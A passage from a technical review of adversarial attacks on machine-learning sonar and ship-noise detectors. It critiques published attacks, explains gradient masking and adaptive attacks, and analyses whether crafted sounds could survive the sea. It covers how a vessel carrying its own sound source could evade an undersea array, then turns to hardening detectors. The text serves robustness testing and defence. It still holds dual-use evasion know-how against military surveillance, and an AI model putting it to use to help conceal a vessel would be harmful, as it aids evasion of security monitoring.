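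| 0.04 | 24.7% / 12.2% | 12.7% / 3.5% | 22.4% / 19.9% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% / 8.8% | 9.0% / 3.0% | 20.8% / 17.8% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.06 | 13.2% / 6.9% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 20.1% / 18.7% | 0% / 0% |

On DeepShip, PGD reduced ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT to nearly 0%, and STM to about 15%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks withstand small perturbations better than transformers. But they normalised the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the transformers, so the same perturbation was twice as large relative to the transformers' data. A fairer comparison uses a perturbation size of 0.02 for the convolutional networks and 0.01 for the transformers. Under PGD at those sizes, the convolutional networks ResNet18 and DenseNet169 keep 53.6% and 12.0% accuracy, while the transformers STM and UATRT keep 23.3% and 8.1%. ResNet18 still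 does best, but DenseNet169 falls between the two transformers.

The same problem affects their advice on normalisation. In a separate experiment on ShipsEar, a standard deviation of 1 generally gave higher accuracy under attack than 0.5. They suggest that the smaller spread amplifies high-frequency perturbations. A simpler explanation is that they halved the spread of the data but kept the perturbation size fixed, which made the attack 6 dB stronger relative to the signal. Rescaling the spectrogram afterwards neither helps nor hinders an opponent who adds sound to the water. The simpler explanation does not fit one result, in which 0.5 gave better protection against perturbations larger than 0.025 with STM and a different kind of input.

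That input was a set of Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), computed by applying a cosine transform to the logarithms of the Mel bands, which packs most of the information into a few numbers. With MFCCs, ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT had a clean accuracy of about 92% and STM nearly 90%. The networks resisted attacks better than with Mel spectrograms, especially for perturbations below 0.04. At 0.06, accuracy still fell below 20% for the convolutional networks and below 30% for the transformers. Feng and colleagues credit the cosine transform with suppressing part of the perturbation. This is plausible, but the attacker changed the MFCCs directly, and a change of 0.01 in a coefficient isn't the same change in sound as 0.01 in a Mel band. To compare the two inputs fairly, the analyst would have to perturb the waveform and compute both inputs from the result.

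### How far the ship-noise results reach

Feng and colleagues changed spectrograms rather than sound, so the attacker could alter each value separately, as in the earlier linear example. A real sound cannot do this. Lowering a value is particularly difficult at sea, since the added sound has to cancel some of the existing sound. Changing spectrograms also doesn't test whether a crafted sound would reach a hydrophone intact. The attacker also knew each clip exactly, including its background noise, which a submarine crew cannot know in advance. Crafting one perturbation on some recorded clips and testing it on others would be more realistic.

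The study also expresses the size of each perturbation as an SNR of about 15 to 24 dB and concludes that people could not hear it. Nobody could have tested this by listening, because the study produced no altered sound. The SNRs also look wrong. FGSM changes almost every value by exactly the chosen size, so raising that size from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the perturbation's power by 36 and should lower the SNR by 15.6 dB. The reported SNRs fall by only 7.0 to 8.4 dB. The calculation would give a fall of 7.8 dB if it treated the spectrogram values as powers and did not square them. The reported figures should not be read as the SNR of a sound in water.

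The random split by clip probably inflated the clean accuracy through data leakage, so some of the drop in accuracy under attack may come from disrupting details the detector had memorised.

Finally, the attacks only had to make the network name the wrong class, whereas an intruder has to avoid an alarm. Three of the study's illustrated examples for ResNet18 do correspond to detection errors. The network classified a clip from the class of fishing boats and tugs and another from the class of ocean liners as background noise, which amounts to two missed detections. It also classified a clip of background noise as an ocean liner, which amounts to a false alarm. The attack was not designed to produce either kind of error. Making "background noise" the target for every ship clip would have been closer to an attack on a detector.

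The results show that ship-noise classifiers can be as fragile as image classifiers when an attacker controls their input directly. This is close to a realistic threat from an opponent on the data link. Whether an opponent in the water could exploit the same weakness is worth testing further.

### Whale calls and sonar images

Kurtin and Yu, two Texas high-school students, attacked an underwater detector in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*. They trained a network to decide whether a two-second recording contained a right whale's call, a task closer to surveillance than naming ship types is. The network was right 92.5% of the time, but most of their attacks made it label most clips "no whale".

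They also tested an attacker without access to the network's internals, who trained a substitute on 54,503 recordings labelled with the original network's answers. Large FGSM perturbations built on the substitute also worked on the original, though less well than direct attacks. Perturbations from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips an answer, fooled the substitute but had no effect on the original. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary can easily fall short of another's. Testing only the smallest perturbations would therefore underestimate how well attacks transfer between networks.

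Few attacks on underwater sound appear to have been published since 2023. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) designs sounds for an interfering source to send, but tests them on simulated signals. In their survey of sonar research, Aubard and colleagues counted only four papers on adversarial attacks, including the one by Feng and colleagues. Another of the four adds noise during training to improve a detector.

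The remaining two concern side-scan sonar, which sends pulses to both sides of a vehicle and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) uses a simple model of how these pictures form. In the usual version, a point's brightness depends on the strength of the sound reaching it, how well the seabed there reflects sound, and the angle at which the sound strikes. The attack splits an image into three parameters of this kind, changes them along the gradient, and computes a new image from the result. On a three-class image set, it reduced a ResNet-101 network's accuracy to 7.3% in one step and to 0% with repeated steps. When aimed at a particular wrong class, it succeeded 97% of the time.

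Attacking the parameters should produce more plausible images than changing pixels one by one. The attack is still calculated on stored images, and to carry it out an opponent would have to reshape or cover an object on the seabed. Although the numbers do not apply to passive sonar, an attack on a hydrophone array could use the same approach by adjusting the frequencies, levels and timing of a sound source and computing the spectrogram from them.

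*ROSAR* (2024) used PGD against a network that finds objects in side-scan images. Aubard and colleagues describe the attacks as targeting errors similar to those caused by missing lines of data. Such gaps also occur without an attacker. In one survey mission, wind and waves lifted the sonar out of the water, black lines appeared in the image, and the network missed a wall. A test of an undersea detector should include faults like this, because an attack that does no more damage than an ordinary fault is not the defender's main problem.

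### Recognising a weak attack

If few attacks succeed, either the detector is robust or the attacks are weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all reported by their inventors to work against white-box attacks. Seven appeared strong because their gradients steered the attacks in the wrong direction. Better attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

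They list five warning signs, which the table turns into checks for a detector. The last row is a control.

| Comparison | Result to expect from a sound attack |
|---|---|
| PGD with FGSM | PGD hides at least as many contacts, and more iterations never help the defender |
| Larger budget with smaller | More contacts disappear, and all of them do if the budget is large enough |
| White-box with black-box attack | The white-box attack does at least as well |
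| PGD with random search | 100,000 random perturbations per contact find no success that PGD missed |
| Crafted perturbation with random noise of equal power | The noise hides far fewer contacts |

For an anomaly detector, the analyst can calculate a perturbation budget large enough to hide a given contact. Subtracting the contact recording from any normal recording that scores below the threshold gives a perturbation that hides the contact, because adding it to the contact recording produces the normal one. If PGD fails with a budget of that size, the attack is at fault. The smallest such difference across many normal recordings is an upper limit on the smallest perturbation needed.

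A large-budget test may also reveal abnormal inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly even though they lie far from all its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that such inputs can exist. A small-budget attack that starts from a vessel's sound may never reach them, so the analyst should also run the search described earlier, which starts from random noise.

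The results of Feng and colleagues pass the first check, since PGD did at least as well as FGSM for every network and perturbation size. STM's results fail the second, because its accuracy under PGD levels off near 19% and rises slightly between 0.05 and 0.06, while UATRT's drops to 0%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that STM is more robust, but it may equally mean that the attack got stuck. Each of the five classes makes up between 18% and 22% of the test clips, so a single class that the attack barely affected could account for all the remaining accuracy. Feng and colleagues do not give the number of iterations or restarts, and they ran no random-noise control.

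A random-noise control is easy to run and informative. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024), a study of radio signals, random noise caused no major drop in accuracy, while crafted perturbations often fooled the same networks. But random noise cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An opponent who follows the gradient might find one in seconds.

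### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

A model has masked gradients if its gradient doesn't lead the attacker towards inputs that would fool it. Those inputs still exist, and another method may find them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes, all of which could arise in a sonar system by accident.

Some processing steps have no useful gradient. If a detector rounds each spectrogram value to a whole decibel, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the detector normally to get the score, but replace such a step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can return its input unchanged, because a rounded value is close to the original.

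Other systems make random changes, such as shifting each clip by a random amount before scoring it. A gradient computed for one shift may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random shifts and look for a perturbation that works on most of them.

The third cause is a gradient that shrinks to nothing or grows without limit as it passes through many stages of calculation, for instance in a system that repeatedly cleans up a spectrogram before scoring it. Athalye and colleagues avoid needing the clean-up step's gradient by searching only among inputs that the step leaves unchanged. A much simpler version of the problem can affect any detector whose developers convert a raw score s to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At a raw score of 20, the result differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The computed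 gradient is then exactly zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. Attacking the raw score solves the problem. A very confident classifier can cause the same difficulty, which is one possible explanation for STM's last 19%.

These remedies are examples of adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with a particular defence in mind. Carlini and colleagues think tests without them are of very limited use. Standard attacks with standard settings were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that an opponent could easily fix. In their work on whale calls, for example, Kurtin and Yu blurred each spectrogram slightly to smooth out the perturbation, and accuracy under attack improved a great deal. But blurring is differentiable, so an attacker could include it in the gradient calculation and search for smoother perturbations that survive it. Kurtin and Yu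 don't describe testing against such an attack.

An adaptive attack on an undersea array should account for every part of the system that could raise an alarm. If a plain energy detector runs beside the learned one, the attacker has to stay below both thresholds. The attacker can express each score as a distance above its threshold, in standard deviations, and use PGD to lower the larger one at each step. In the LoRa study, a perturbation built to fool one of two classifiers worked less well on the other, while one built for both worked well against each.

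Several tools make this work more systematic. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines different attacks that need no manual tuning. The ensemble is a good first test for a classifier, but an analyst would have to adapt it to an anomaly score. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) provides six automatic indicators that an attack has gone wrong, with a fix for each, and tests them on more than 15 models.

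Passing such checks does not prove robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs of Athalye and colleagues as a complete test, although some defences with masked gradients show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might not cover every case. An analyst who finds that PGD hides 10% of contacts has therefore shown that an attacker with the same budget can hide at least 10%. A second team with time to study the detector and a reason to want it to fail may well hide more.

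## Testing whether a perturbation survives the sea

An opponent in the water can only emit sound, which changes on its way to the hydrophones. Even if a perturbation works on stored recordings, the analyst still has to find out whether any sound emitted at sea could have the same effect.

### Edits that match no sound

Some edits to a spectrogram correspond to no sound. Suppose a detector takes a two-second clip of 16,000 samples and measures the energy in 512-sample windows that start 128 samples apart. The spectrogram then has 122 time steps with 257 frequencies each, or about 31,000 values. The clip has only 16,000 samples to adjust, and most of them fall in four overlapping windows, so changing the sound to alter one spectrogram value also alters its neighbours. Most value-by-value changes, like those in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning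 Models*, therefore correspond to no real waveform.

Added sound can't lower the energy at will either. If the existing sound at some time and frequency has amplitude A and the added sound has amplitude P, the resulting power is

A² + P² + 2AP cos θ

where θ is the phase difference, or how far apart the two waves are in their cycles. Take an added sound 20 dB weaker than the existing one, so that P is a tenth of A. The level falls by 0.9 dB if the waves exactly oppose each other and rises by 0.8 dB if they are in step. With a random phase difference, the average power rises by 0.04 dB. An opponent who wants to lower a value therefore has to control the phase at the hydrophone. It might attempt this for a vessel's steady tones, but not for sea noise, which nobody can predict.

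### What reaches the hydrophone

Radio engineers face a similar problem. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, treat the received signal as a sum of parts that have travelled along different paths. For sound in the sea, the equivalent is

y = h_v ∗ x + h_p ∗ δ + n

where x is the vessel's sound, δ is the perturbation as emitted, and n is the noise at the hydrophone. The channels h_v and h_p describe the paths from the vessel and from the perturbation's source. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up copies of a sound, each with the delay and strength of one route through the water. Attacks on recorded data leave out h_p. When Kim and colleagues did the same in simulations of radio receivers, weak perturbations had almost no effect on accuracy.

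Distance makes the perturbation weaker. If sound spreads equally in all directions, a perturbation that must arrive R decibels below the vessel's noise needs a source level of

SL_p = SL_v − R + 20 log₁₀ (d_p / d_v)

where SL_v is the vessel's source level, and d_p and d_v are the distances from the hydrophone to the perturbation's source and to the vessel. Suppose the perturbation must arrive 20 dB below a ship's noise, from ten times the ship's distance. The extra distance costs 20 dB, so the source has to be as loud as the ship itself. Any hydrophone closer to the source than to the ship will then hear the source as the louder of the two. In shallow water, where sound may spread only sideways, the extra distance costs 10 dB and the source can be 10 dB quieter than the ship.

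Seawater absorbs less sound at the frequencies that ship detectors use most. It absorbs a little over 1 dB per kilometre at 10 kHz but only about 0.03 dB at 500 Hz. A perturbation that relies on high-frequency detail fades over a few kilometres, but absorption has little effect on one below 1 kHz.

Timing errors matter much more. Sound travels 1.5 metres in a millisecond, and one cycle at 500 Hz lasts two milliseconds. If the opponent's estimate of the path length is wrong by 1.5 metres, the perturbation arrives half a cycle early or late. This reverses its sign, so a sound meant to cancel part of a tone strengthens it instead. Over 3 km, an error of 0.05% in the assumed speed of sound also shifts the arrival by a millisecond, and a temperature difference of about 0.2 °C is enough to cause that error. At 50 Hz, a millisecond is only a twentieth of a cycle and has little effect.

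Echoes add further delayed copies of the perturbation. If two copies of equal strength arrive 10 milliseconds apart, they cancel at frequencies spaced 100 Hz apart and reinforce each other halfway between. This leaves stripes in a spectrogram that move as the ship moves. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025) proposes a filter to reduce these artefacts and studies their effect on ship classification using recordings from DeepShip and VTUAD. A vessel and a perturbation source in different places produce different stripes, so the opponent would have to predict both sets.

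Movement also changes a sound's frequency, an effect called the Doppler shift. If a submarine approaches the hydrophone at 4 knots, its 500 Hz tone arrives about 0.7 Hz higher. A perturbation played from a stationary source does not shift, so it drifts out of step with the submarine's tone by a full cycle every 1.5 seconds. If it weakens the tone at the start of a two-second clip, it will strengthen it 0.7 seconds later. At the higher frequencies used for underwater communication, Omeke and colleagues report that Doppler effects can smear a signal over more than 10 Hz even when the platforms move slowly.

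Beamforming also makes an attack from a distant source harder. Against an ideal array of forty hydrophones steered at the ship, the source in the distance example would have to be about 16 dB louder than the ship, and it would appear as a strong contact on its own bearing. The source also can't control what each hydrophone receives, because its position determines the delays between the hydrophones.

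### One sound for many recordings and paths

Because an opponent can't know the background noise in advance, it needs a universal perturbation, a single added sound that works on many recordings. To find one, a tester looks for the δ within the budget that gives the lowest average anomaly score:

(1/N) × [s(x₁ + δ) + s(x₂ + δ) + … + s(x_N + δ)]

where x₁ to x_N are recordings of contacts. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses the same kind of average against networks that decode radio messages. One of its attacks works like PGD, except that each step follows the average of the gradients from all the examples.

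A universal perturbation fools a network less often than one made for a particular signal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested both kinds on networks that identify individual radio transmitters by slight flaws in their hardware. Perturbations made separately for each signal, and 40 dB weaker than the signal, fooled two of the networks almost every time. A universal perturbation of the same power fooled one of them about 80% of the time and the other about 60%.

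The tester can average over paths in the same way. The method, expectation over transformation, comes from image research, where the transformations include rotations and other changes in how a camera sees an object. A textbook from eCampusOntario notes that the method also measures the size of the perturbation after the transformation. For the array, each term of the average becomes

s(h_v ∗ x + h_p ∗ δ + n)

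with a different pair of channels and a different stretch of noise each time.

Averaging has limits that the tester can calculate. Suppose the timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If the perturbation's effect depends on arriving in step with a tone of frequency f, the share of the effect that survives on average is

exp(−(2πfσ)² / 2)

With σ at one millisecond, about 95% of the effect survives at 50 Hz and less than 1% at 500 Hz. Averaging cannot restore the effect at 500 Hz, but the tester can use it to find perturbations that don't need precise timing, such as those that only add energy. The calculation therefore rules out some attacks, but the tester still needs to try others.

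### A ladder of tests

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that favour the attacker and go to sea only if the perturbation survives them.

| Test | What the tester does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Adds the perturbation to the sound samples and computes the spectrogram from the result | Excludes edits that match no sound |
| Simulated channel | Sends the vessel's sound and the perturbation through separate modelled paths | Loss, echoes and delays |
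| Many random channels | Crafts the perturbation on some simulated paths and tests it on others | Paths the opponent can't know exactly |
| Tank | Plays both sounds through real equipment in still water | Imperfect loudspeakers and hydrophones |
| Sea trial | Plays both sounds to a real array | Real noise, movement and weather |

The waveform test sets an upper limit on how well an attack can work through the sea, because the tester can add to the recording any sound that a source could deliver to the hydrophone. If a thorough attack on the recording finds no perturbation of a given received power that fools the detector, then probably no perturbation that arrives through a channel with that power will fool it either.

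To simulate the channel, the tester needs the vessel's sound as it was before it travelled through the water. Sun and colleagues point out that recordings made at sea don't supply this, because they combine the source with the effects of the path. Their benchmark instead generates the source sound and passes it through BELLHOP, a program that follows beams of sound through the water. KRAKEN calculates modes, the patterns in which sound travels between the surface and the seabed. The tester gives these programs the speed of sound at each depth, the properties of the surface and seabed, and the positions of the source and receiver. The computed path is a filter, so the attack software can pass the gradient back through it to the emitted sound. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* reports that computing the path once and reusing it made each step of the attack about 60 to 140 times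 faster. This speedup applies when the receiver stays in one place, as it does on the seabed.

Random channels can suffer from the same data leakage as ship recordings. If the tester crafts and tests a perturbation on paths computed from the same day's temperatures, the test paths will closely resemble the ones used for crafting. It is better to use different days or seasons for crafting and testing. Even if a perturbation fails on all of 300 independent test paths, it could still work on up to about 1% of all such paths (at 95% confidence). For comparison, random noise with the same power at the hydrophone should go through the same paths.

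Tank tests are easy to repeat but don't reproduce sea conditions well. *Data-aided Underwater Acoustic Ray Propagation Modeling* (2022) describes a tank as strongly reverberant and so sensitive to echoes that small irregularities in the walls matter. A tank may also be too small, since one wavelength at 500 Hz is 3 metres, which may be the tank's full width. Testers can scale distances down and frequencies up by a factor of 100, so that 5 metres stands in for 500 and 50 kHz for 500 Hz, but then they are no longer testing the equipment they would use at sea. A perturbation that fails in a tank because of the strong echoes might still work in open water, and one that succeeds may have done so partly because the water in the tank was still.

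For a sea trial, the tester can use a workboat or a loudspeaker playing a known sound as the target, so no real vessel has to be concealed. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) describes two experiments off Israel that tested whether receivers could tell a legitimate transmitter from an attacker's by how the sound arrived. In the first, in May 2017, one transmitter was on a pier and another on a boat, and three receivers hung from buoys and a smaller boat. The water was about 25 metres deep, with waves of more than 1.5 metres. A trial of a crafted sound could use a similar layout, although these experiments didn't involve deceiving a learned classifier.

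A sea trial needs many passes to give a clear answer. Suppose the array detects 90% of passes with random noise and 60% of passes with the crafted sound. The tester needs about 32 passes of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size. The two kinds should alternate, because a change in the weather could otherwise look like a successful attack.

### Evidence from water, air and radio

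No tank or sea test of a crafted perturbation against a learned sonar detector appears to be public. Aubard and colleagues list only attacks that change images or spectrograms. Navies may well have run such tests in secret.

The closest public work on underwater signals is a simulation. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, models a vessel, a separate source of interference and a single receiver. Three networks had to distinguish lower tones, which represented an intruder, from higher ones. They were right 96 to 98% of the time without interference and almost never with it. In two illustrated cases, the interfering sound had about a tenth and a twentieth of the amplitude of the intruder's sound.

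This is good evidence that having to emit a sound does not in itself stop an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether the attack would work at sea. The model covers a flat area 100 metres across with no echoes from the surface or seabed, and every position is known exactly. The source of interference was only about 8 metres from the vessel, so distance put the attack at almost no disadvantage. It was also on the same bearing as the vessel, so beamforming could not have separated the two. Each perturbation was made for one recording, including its noise, and the study leaves universal perturbations for later work.

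Experiments in air have used more realistic paths. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) attacked a system that locates a flying drone in a room from the sound of its rotors. One loudspeaker played a single universal perturbation, and a model trained on room acoustics simulated the echoes. The average position error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from just under 0.05 to 0.37. The attack worked throughout the room, although the sound's path changed with the drone's position. The loudspeaker's position hardly mattered, and white noise did little to weaken the attack.

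However, Shor and colleagues allowed the perturbation up to half of the drone sound's average power, while the threat model for the strait allows a tenth. Under a much tighter limit, the perturbation still raised the error to about 0.22. The researchers also found a defence in which the drone changes the timing of its rotors. This shifts the drone's own sound but not the loudspeaker's, and the drone uses the difference to subtract the perturbation. The defence brought the error back below 0.06. A passive array can't use this defence because it doesn't control the noise of the vessel it is listening for.

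Crafted sounds played through the air have fooled speech systems for years. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested such sounds through a loudspeaker and over the radio. In *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021), a device played a universal perturbation while the attacker spoke, and in one set of tests the system accepted the wrong person every time. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), a trigger sound played from one metre away still caused a speech recogniser to get at least 80% of words wrong, but the attacker had tampered with the model's training beforehand.

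Other speech results are less encouraging for an attacker. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that made four noise-removal networks produce gibberish and also worked through simulated room echoes. But computing each perturbation took about an hour for one short recording, and perturbations made for one network failed on the others. The researchers could not find an inaudible universal perturbation, even when the background noise and the room stayed the same. An undersea attacker doesn't need to hide the perturbation from human listeners, so it may be able to use a larger one, but its signals would travel along much more variable paths.

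Radio studies give the most direct evidence on whether a perturbation still works when the channel changes. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) tests crafted perturbations against a learned 5G receiver in simulation. On the channels they were crafted for, the perturbations made the receiver fail to decode nearly every block of data. On new channels, at a power 12 dB below the signal, perturbations made with one loss function spoiled 0.014% of blocks, while those made with another spoiled 23%. The more successful ones concentrated on the pilot symbols, which are known reference signals that occupy the same positions in every transmission. At 4 dB below the signal, both kinds spoiled about three-quarters of blocks. A tester who tries only one loss function could therefore mistake a poor attack for protection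 by the channel. Saini and colleagues added the perturbations at the antennas and don't present them as an attack that someone could carry out over the air.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* that conventional attacks often fail under random channels. To address this, they combine gradients from many sampled channels, a method they tested in both simulated and physical channels.

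Ma and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker knows little about the target. They crafted a universal perturbation using their own ten transmitters and a substitute network, then added it to recordings of ten other transmitters analysed by a different type of network. With the perturbation 18 dB below the signal, that network misidentified 81.7% of packets, compared with less than 1% for random noise. This is close to the maximum of 90%, because strong universal perturbations made the network assign every packet to the same transmitter, which had sent one packet in ten.

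This result only partly carries over to sonar. Ma and colleagues added the perturbation digitally rather than transmitting it. Each packet also begins with a publicly known pattern, which an attacker can use to time the perturbation. The perturbation worked less well without this timing, and ship noise contains no such pattern.

Arrays have received less attention. In *T-ADD*, attacks on a simulated array of eight radio antennas raised the typical error in estimating a signal's direction to between 8.6 and 9.5 degrees, at an SNR of 6 dB. The attacks directly changed the network's input, a table of how the signals at different antennas relate to each other. A real source could not set each entry separately, so these figures are best read as an upper limit.

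### Does the ocean protect the detector?

There is a reasonable case that the sea makes a detector harder to fool. An attacker transmitting from a distance has to produce a loud signal, predict its path to within a fraction of a wavelength, and keep up with a moving vessel. A passive hydrophone also transmits nothing the attacker could use to measure that path. An array of hydrophones makes the attack harder still. Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one radio receiver did not fool a second receiver with a different channel.

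The opponent can average over the channels it might meet. Kim and colleagues fooled several receivers with one perturbation made for all of them jointly, and in the drone and 5G studies, single perturbations also worked on paths other than those used to make them. But the test paths in these studies came from the same room or the same statistical model as the paths used for crafting. An opponent at sea also has to guess the temperature layers and the seabed, and if it guesses wrong, it will average over the wrong channels.

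The other reply is that the opponent can put the source on the vessel, as the threat model for the strait assumes. The two channels are then nearly the same, and the received signal becomes

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

The distance penalty disappears, the perturbation has the same Doppler shift as the vessel, and the array can't separate the two by direction. This is the more serious objection because these effects together remove most of the ocean's protection.

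Placing the sound source on the submarine doesn't remove every obstacle. A submarine is dozens of metres long and makes noise from several places on its hull. Suppose the source is 30 metres from a noisy machine. As the vessel passes the hydrophone, the difference between the two sound paths can change by up to 60 metres, or 20 wavelengths at 500 Hz, so the perturbation can't stay in phase with the machine's tone. Echoes and background noise also vary, and the added sound still makes the vessel louder to a plain energy detector. These obstacles mainly affect attacks that try to cancel sound. They matter less for a perturbation that changes the detector's score by adding energy, if the detector is vulnerable to that.

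The ocean probably protects least against false alarms, because decoys and imitations don't have to cancel anything, and distortion along the way may make an unfamiliar sound even more unusual.

The sea should defeat most perturbations that come from a distance and depend on exact timing. It is unclear whether it would defeat one emitted by the vessel itself, and a detector's owner shouldn't count on that without a test on the array in question. The shifting echoes that provide this protection also distort the sound of every ferry and cargo ship, which widens the spread of normal scores and makes faint vessels easier to miss.

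## Hardening the detector itself

A vessel that carries its own sound source avoids most of the obstacles that stop a distant attacker, so the detector itself must be harder to fool. Developers can train it on attacks, clean up its inputs, or build it so that small changes in the input provably cause only small changes in its score. All of these can make it worse at detecting faint contacts, the ones an undersea array most needs to catch.

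### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs generated against it as it learns. The aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a training input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and δ is a perturbation within the budget ε. The maximum is an attack, the minimum is ordinary training, and the software alternates between them. For each batch of inputs it runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. It has to craft new perturbations for every batch, because the old ones lose their effect as the weights change. With ten PGD steps per batch, training can easily take ten times as long.

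The formula needs a label y for each input, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples. PGD can still raise the scores of normal recordings, so training on these altered recordings can teach the detector to resist false alarms. But the detector never sees a hiding attack in training, because that attack lowers the score of an anomaly and there are no anomalies to perturb. The usual solution is to make artificial anomalies.

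*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show why the choice of artificial anomalies for training matters. Suppose normal inputs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, real anomalies vary around 4 in the same way, and an opponent can shift any input by 0.5. If the artificial anomalies also lie around 4, the best detector sets its threshold halfway, at 2, and misclassifies about 7% of attacked inputs of each kind. If they lie around 7, the threshold moves to 3.5 and the detector misses half of the attacked anomalies. A detector trained on loud trawlers as stand-ins for intruders could miss a quiet submarine for the same reason. The artificial anomalies also have to be varied, because if they all lie on one side of the normal data, the detector may accept anything on the other side.

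RODEO makes its anomalies from normal images with the help of text:

1. It finds words close in meaning to the name of the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases for defects, such as "broken screw".
2. It adds noise to a normal image and has an image generator remove the noise, steering the result towards one of the new descriptions.
3. It discards any result that still fits the original name too well.
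4. It trains a classifier adversarially on the normal and artificial images. The classifier's output for the artificial class serves as the anomaly score.

A partly overlapping team developed COBRA, which needs no text or image generator (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*). COBRA applies at least two harsh distortions to a normal image, such as shuffling its quarters, blurring it or pasting one part over another. A separate network then measures how typical the result is. If the result is no stranger than most normal images, COBRA distorts it again.

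COBRA also adds a training term that pushes each image away from its own distorted version. The usual way of learning embeddings pulls slightly altered copies of one image together and pushes all other images away, which would push normal images away from each other and narrow the gap between normal and abnormal ones. On four image datasets, adding this term alone raised the average AUROC under attack from 60.8% to 67.7%.

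Shuffling the quarters of a steady ferry recording still leaves a recording of a ferry, so sound needs different distortions. Developers could add machinery tones at unusual frequencies, change the spacing between blade tones, or mix in a simulated vessel near the limit of detection. A filter like COBRA's would still be useful because some of the resulting sounds would resemble normal traffic. Making these changes to the waveform before computing the spectrogram would keep the sounds physically possible.

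### Results on image benchmarks

The AUROCs in the table are all for CIFAR-10, an image dataset. Each test treated one of the ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and the table gives the average over the classes. The attacks lowered the scores of anomalies and raised those of normal images. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks that need no manual tuning. PatchCore stores embeddings of small patches of normal images and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored embeddings.

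| Detector (image data) | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | 16.6% | 8.7% | – |
| PatchCore | 68.3% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| COBRA | 83.7% | 65.9% | 62.3% | 47.4% |
| RODEO | 87.4% | – | – | 70.2% |

RODEO also scored 69.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The AutoAttack figures for Deep SVDD and PatchCore may come from a variant, Adaptive AutoAttack, since the COBRA study uses both names for that test. PGD lowered Deep SVDD's score more than the AutoAttack ensemble did, which is a good reason to run both attacks and keep the worse result.

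An AUROC below 50% means that the detector scores the anomaly lower than the normal image in more than half of random pairs. At 2.5%, it does so in 97.5% of them. The defender can't fix this by reversing the scores, because the reversed PatchCore would have an AUROC of only 31.7% on unattacked images, and the defender doesn't know in advance which inputs an opponent has altered.

Part of the fall in AUROC comes from raising the scores of normal images, as in the attacks by Lo and colleagues, and a submarine can't do that. If PatchCore's scores followed bell curves of equal width and half of the shift came from the normal images, attacking only the anomalies would have left an AUROC of about 23%, still far worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

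The comparison between COBRA and RODEO is not quite fair. COBRA was trained against perturbations of 4/255 but tested at 8/255, and RODEO uses an image generator and a text-and-image model that learned from tens of millions of pictures. The generator seems to matter little on CIFAR-10. When RODEO used ordinary photographs from another collection as the artificial anomalies, its AUROC was 87.3% on clean images and 69.3% under PGD attack. With random noise as the anomalies, its AUROC fell to 64.4% on clean images and 15.2% under attack.

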